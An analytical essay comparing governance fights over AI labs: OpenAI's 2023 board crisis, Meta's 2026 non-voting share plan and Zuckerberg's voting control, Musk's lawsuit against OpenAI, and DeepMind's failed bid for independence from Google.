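The directors could dismiss Altman but could not make anyone work for his replacement. OpenAI's main assets were its researchers' skills, computing power supplied by Microsoft, and models that Microsoft already had a licence to use. Nadella said that week that Microsoft had the rights and ability to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. If the staff had left, the non-profit would have kept legal control of a nearly empty company while the same people continued the same work under a board it could not influence. Even a director who thought Altman unsafe could reasonably have preferred his return.

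Employees also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without Altman. A threat to quit together is usually hard to organise because each person fears being the only one to leave, but Microsoft's offer removed most of that fear. Some employees later told reporters that they had never wanted to work at Microsoft, so fewer might have left than signed, but the directors gave in before the threat was tested.

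The directors worsened their position by telling Microsoft only minutes before the announcement and explaining little to the staff. Toner has defended the secrecy, saying that Altman would have worked to undermine the board if he had known a vote was coming. That is a good reason for secrecy before the vote, but it does not explain why the directors stayed silent for the next four days, when a few examples might have kept some employees from signing.

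Only OpenAI's old directors could appoint their successors, so Altman's supporters still needed their agreement. The directors used this power to keep him off the first new board and to obtain an outside investigation. Both concessions ended in March 2024, when the law firm WilmerHale finished the investigation and Altman rejoined the board. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The new board commissioned the review and published only the summary, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers treated complaints such as Toner's, which concerned both trust and safety.

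The OpenAI Foundation can now replace every commercial director, a power close to the one that failed in 2023. Its safety committee can also halt a single model, and this power may be easier to use because employees are less likely to revolt over a delay than over the loss of their chief executive.

### Meta's need for money and Zuckerberg's need for votes

At Meta, Zuckerberg controlled the shareholder vote, and the directors had little power over him except that he needed them to propose the charter change. The company also had reason to seek approval from a special committee of disinterested directors, because such approval helps protect a controlling shareholder's deal in court, as EIN Presswire's *Special Committees in Conflict Transactions* explains. Zuckerberg could have replaced directors who refused him, but a court would have been less inclined to trust a committee whose members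 he had just chosen to approve the change.

The dispute began with Meta's spending. In the third quarter of 2026, its capital spending of nearly $35 billion exceeded its operating cash flow by more than $2 billion, according to the Swedish report *Mark Zuckerberg kan sälja Meta-aktier*, from Dagens PS. According to Rijo's *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (2026), management had told the board in May that Meta would need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, beginning as early as that autumn. Borrowing that much could hurt the company's credit rating, and Zuckerberg would not support a large stock sale that reduced his voting power.

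Meta's share sales alone posed little danger to Mark Zuckerberg's voting majority. CNA reports that he held 342.4 million shares, which gave him 13.4% of the company and 60.6% of the votes. If Meta was worth $1.7 trillion, as Mint reports, each share was worth about $665. Selling $300 billion of new one-vote shares would have added about 450 million votes and reduced his share of the vote to 56%. Meta could have sold nearly $800 billion of stock before his share fell to half.

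Zuckerberg could lose control much faster by selling his own stock, because he would lose ten votes with each Class B share he sold. California's November ballot included Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' assets, and Los Angeles Times' *How Meta struck a deal to keep Mark Zuckerberg in California* (2026) estimates that he might owe about $12 billion. In July he told Robert Kimmitt, the lead independent director, that the tax could force him to sell enough stock to leave him with less than 53% of the votes, according to The Straits Times' *Meta offers Zuckerberg new shares to keep him in California*. Selling $12 billion of Class B stock would have left him with about 59%, so his estimate must either assume much larger sales, perhaps partly to pay the tax on the sales themselves, or count only some of his shares.

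### What each side refused

Both sides liked the idea of the non-voting shares, called Class C stock. If every shareholder received some, Zuckerberg could sell his without losing any votes. But the three directors on the special committee thought it unfair to other shareholders for him to sell shares without giving up any control.

Zuckerberg can keep his extra votes after leaving Meta and can pass control to a person he chooses when he dies. The sunset clause that the committee proposed in June would have ended both rights. It would also have applied if his holding fell below half of what it was when Meta issued the new shares, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Zuckerberg może decydować o Mecie nawet po śmierci*, a Polish account of Washington Post reporting. His lawyer answered that Zuckerberg would not give up power as part of a proposal meant to strengthen the company.

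That summer the lawyer also wrote to the committee that Zuckerberg was considering leaving California, and asked for a pay arrangement "comparable to those recently approved for other founders", with stock awards tied to performance. Mint compares this to the packages Musk has received at Tesla and SpaceX. Zuckerberg draws a salary of $1 a year, and the board has said for years that his existing shares give him enough reason to want the company to do well.

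By early September the three directors were discussing what to do if he would not change his position, including resigning. They could not have outvoted him, and he could have elected their replacements. But three resignations in protest would have alarmed investors just before Meta asked them for money, and left the deal without an approval that a court might respect.

Zuckerberg then told a larger group of directors over dinner that he would put his Palo Alto house up for sale in four days. The directors hurried, and the deal was mostly done by the middle of the month. His threat worked because the directors had little leverage over him: the committee considered his presence at headquarters "critically important", especially for his work with Meta Superintelligence Labs. The committee recalled difficulties during the pandemic, when he had been away from the management team.

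### The compromise, and who approved it

Under the agreement, shareholders would receive one Class C share for each Class A or Class B share they hold after the new charter takes effect on 19 January 2027. Zuckerberg may sell a fifth of his Class C shares immediately. He can sell the rest only with a matching reduction in his votes, but this restriction lapses in quarterly instalments over eight years if he keeps working full time at Meta. If the instalments are equal, each will free about 8.6 million shares.

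The table applies the formula from the theory of founder control to these terms. The last column gives the largest loss to Meta that Zuckerberg would accept in exchange for a personal benefit worth $1 billion to him. The figures leave out any new shares that Meta sells, which would reduce his stake further.

| Stage | Economic stake | Votes | Largest company loss he would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
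| Before the change | 13.4% | 60.6% | $7.5 billion |
| After receiving Class C shares | 13.4% | 60.6% | $7.5 billion |
| After selling the first fifth of them | 12.1% | 60.6% | $8.3 billion |
| After selling all of them | 6.7% | 60.6% | $14.9 billion |

The first fifth could bring Zuckerberg nearly $24 billion, according to estimates from the lawsuits against the plan cited in Fakti.bg's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Scheme*. That is about twice his expected tax bill under Proposition 40, though he would owe other taxes on the sale.

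In return, Zuckerberg promised to live for eight years in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters. The promise has an exception for unforeseen circumstances, and he elects the board that would decide whether to move the headquarters. The directors also avoided giving him a new pay package. Under the agreement, Meta may issue further Class C dividends only if its share price reaches targets that the company calls extraordinary. Those dividends would go to all shareholders, but they would give Zuckerberg more stock to sell without losing votes. He did not give up any votes or accept a sunset clause.

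On 20 October, seven companies through which he holds stock approved the new charter by written consent. They had 56.1% of all votes, and approval required only a bare majority. Meta asked the other shareholders not to send in their votes, which could not have changed the result. Meta also had little legal reason to seek their approval, because under Delaware's 2025 amendments a committee's approval alone can protect most deals of this kind.

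### The attempt of 2016 and the lawsuit of 2026

Zuckerberg had tried this before. In April 2016 Facebook (now Meta) proposed issuing two non-voting shares for each existing share, so that he could give away nearly all his stock during his lifetime and stay in control. His votes carried the proposal at the annual meeting. The earlier plan was stricter in one respect, because he would have lost his majority if he had stopped leading the company, a condition similar to one he refused ten years later.

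Investors sued over the gap between Zuckerberg's votes and his ownership. Their lawyers obtained text messages in which Marc Andreessen, a member of the committee that was supposed to bargain with Zuckerberg, advised him during the negotiations. In September 2017, shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify, the company dropped its plan to issue new shares, according to Mint's *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg*. Zuckerberg said Facebook's rising share price had made the plan unnecessary.

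The committee of 2026 left a better record. Rijo counts 33 meetings in eight months, and directors talked of resigning, which shows they were not taking instructions. Yet investors, led by California's teachers' pension fund and the Danish pension company PFA, brought ten lawsuits within weeks, claiming that the directors breached their duties by giving in to Zuckerberg's pressure. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) quotes some of them as writing, "Zuckerberg has always been fixated with his control."

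On 4 November the Delaware court agreed to hold a hearing in early January on whether to block the plan temporarily. It rejected Meta's request for a full trial before the charter change took effect, according to *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing* (Rutz, 2026). Two weeks later Meta agreed not to issue any Class C shares before or during a trial that starts on 19 April 2027. A planned $60 billion share sale must also wait, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*. The charter may still change in January, which would create the new class without any shares being issued.

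The pension funds have stopped Meta's non-voting share plan for at least some months, though perhaps not for good, after the directors had only softened it. Google faced a similar suit over non-voting shares in 2012, settled it, issued the shares, and later paid their holders $522 million because the shares traded below the voting stock. Each side can use the September quarrel at Meta's trial, since it shows both that the directors resisted a controlling founder and how hard he pressed them.

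Zuckerberg made his August pledge about safety criteria while negotiating with the committee, but no report of the talks mentions anyone asking him to write it into the new charter.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Brockman, claiming that they had taken a charity founded for humanity's benefit and made themselves rich with it. He relied on charitable trust law, which requires an organisation that accepts money for a particular charitable purpose to use it for that purpose, and on the law of unjust enrichment, which requires people to return what they could not fairly keep.

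Normally the attorney general supervises charities, and donors cannot sue over how a charity uses their gifts. To sue, a donor generally has to show that the gift came with definite conditions. Musk had no signed agreement setting out such conditions, so he relied on emails, conversations and OpenAI's founding documents.

These documents give Musk little support on openness. OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation commits it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable." The words "seek" and "when applicable" leave the decision to the directors. When Sutskever wrote to Musk in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and that it need not share its science, Musk answered "Yup."

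Musk had better evidence on the charitable purpose. In private notes from 2017, which became public before the trial, Brockman wrote that it would be wrong to take the non-profit away from Musk. But Musk had himself discussed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company that year, and had wanted majority ownership and control of it. He could therefore object more convincingly to being shut out than to profit itself. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that he was trying to slow down a competitor, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

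On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously decided that Musk had sued too late, so they never had to weigh these arguments. He had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two over unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The judge jury never actually ruled on the merits*. He filed his federal complaint in August 2024, so even the longer limit reached back only to August 2021. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the jurors found he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021.

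The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. He is right that the court did not decide whether OpenAI had wronged anyone, but his appeal is unlikely to succeed because appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact. The judge said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). No ruling on an appeal had become public by early December.

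Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem for anyone trying to enforce a promise of openness, because a company can become less open gradually, as OpenAI did. Donors have little harm to show at the first sign of change, but if they wait until it is obvious, they may be too late to sue. Even if Musk had won, the court might have awarded him money or changed OpenAI's structure without requiring it to publish any weights. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose authority over charities did not depend on a donor's conditions, had already obtained, without a trial, a safety committee with the power to halt releases.

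Sutskever's testimony in the lawsuit is among the best evidence of why OpenAI's board acted in 2023, and he might never have given it otherwise.

### DeepMind and Google

DeepMind's founders were executives seeking protection from the company's owner. Less is known about this contest than about the others, because no court or regulator made the parties disclose anything and most accounts rely on unnamed sources.

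Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 for a reported £400 million. As part of the sale, they obtained promises that Google would not put their technology to military use and that an ethics board would oversee it. Google never announced who sat on that board or what it decided.

The founders then negotiated for years to give DeepMind a separate legal structure of a kind non-profit groups use. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that a body of mostly senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

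The founders had little to bargain with. They had sold their shares, so Google alone could choose DeepMind's directors. DeepMind lost £477 million before tax in 2019, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt in the same accounts. Its revenue came mostly from other parts of Alphabet. The founders could have resigned, but the code, models and computers would have stayed with Google. Altman could threaten to leave because Microsoft was offering him money, chips and a licence to the technology he had been working on. Hassabis had no publicly known offer of that kind.

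The promise on military use also proved weaker than it must have looked in 2014. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. In February 2025 Google revised its published AI principles, removing a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

Hassabis nonetheless gained influence inside Google. In 2023 the company merged its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, into DeepMind and put him in charge of both. He now probably has more say over Google's models than he would have had at the head of an independent laboratory, but he has it as a manager, and Google can take it back.

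### Legal power, money, staff and the threat to leave

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Meta, 2026 | Musk v. OpenAI | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had the legal power | The directors | Zuckerberg, but the board had to propose the change | The court, for claims brought in time | Google |
| Who had the money | Microsoft and other investors | Outside investors, whom Meta needed | Both sides | Google |
| Whom the staff supported | Altman, by more than nine in ten | No known role | No known role | No mass revolt |
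| Who could threaten to leave | Altman and the staff | Zuckerberg, and three directors | Musk, who had already left in 2018 | The founders, without their technology |
| Result on money | The employees' share sale went ahead | No pay package, limits on sales, issue suspended | No damages | Google kept full ownership |
| Result on AI releases | None directly | None | None | No independent veto |

Legal power was decisive only when its holders did not need the other side. Google could fund a laboratory without DeepMind's founders more easily than the founders could fund one without Google. OpenAI's directors could not run a company without its staff. Zuckerberg had the votes to replace Meta's board, but he needed directors whom a judge would consider independent for a deal that stood to benefit him personally, so they were able to bargain seriously for eight months.

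Directors who objected to a model's release would lack that advantage, because publishing a model would not put Zuckerberg on both sides of a deal. The pension funds would also find it harder to sue over a dangerous release than they did to sue over a plan that let him sell $24 billion of stock.

The OpenAI dispute may have had a delayed effect on releases. The board that replaced Altman's opponents created a safety committee in May 2024, and the attorneys general built on that committee in 2025 when they insisted on a power to halt models. The directors who lost in 2023 deserve little credit for that power, but their failure made it harder for officials to accept that appointing a board was enough.

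Meta's compromise could also affect releases, although neither side was bargaining over them. If the court lets the plan proceed and Zuckerberg eventually sells all his Class C shares, he will bear half as much of any loss from a reckless release or an expensive delay as he would now.
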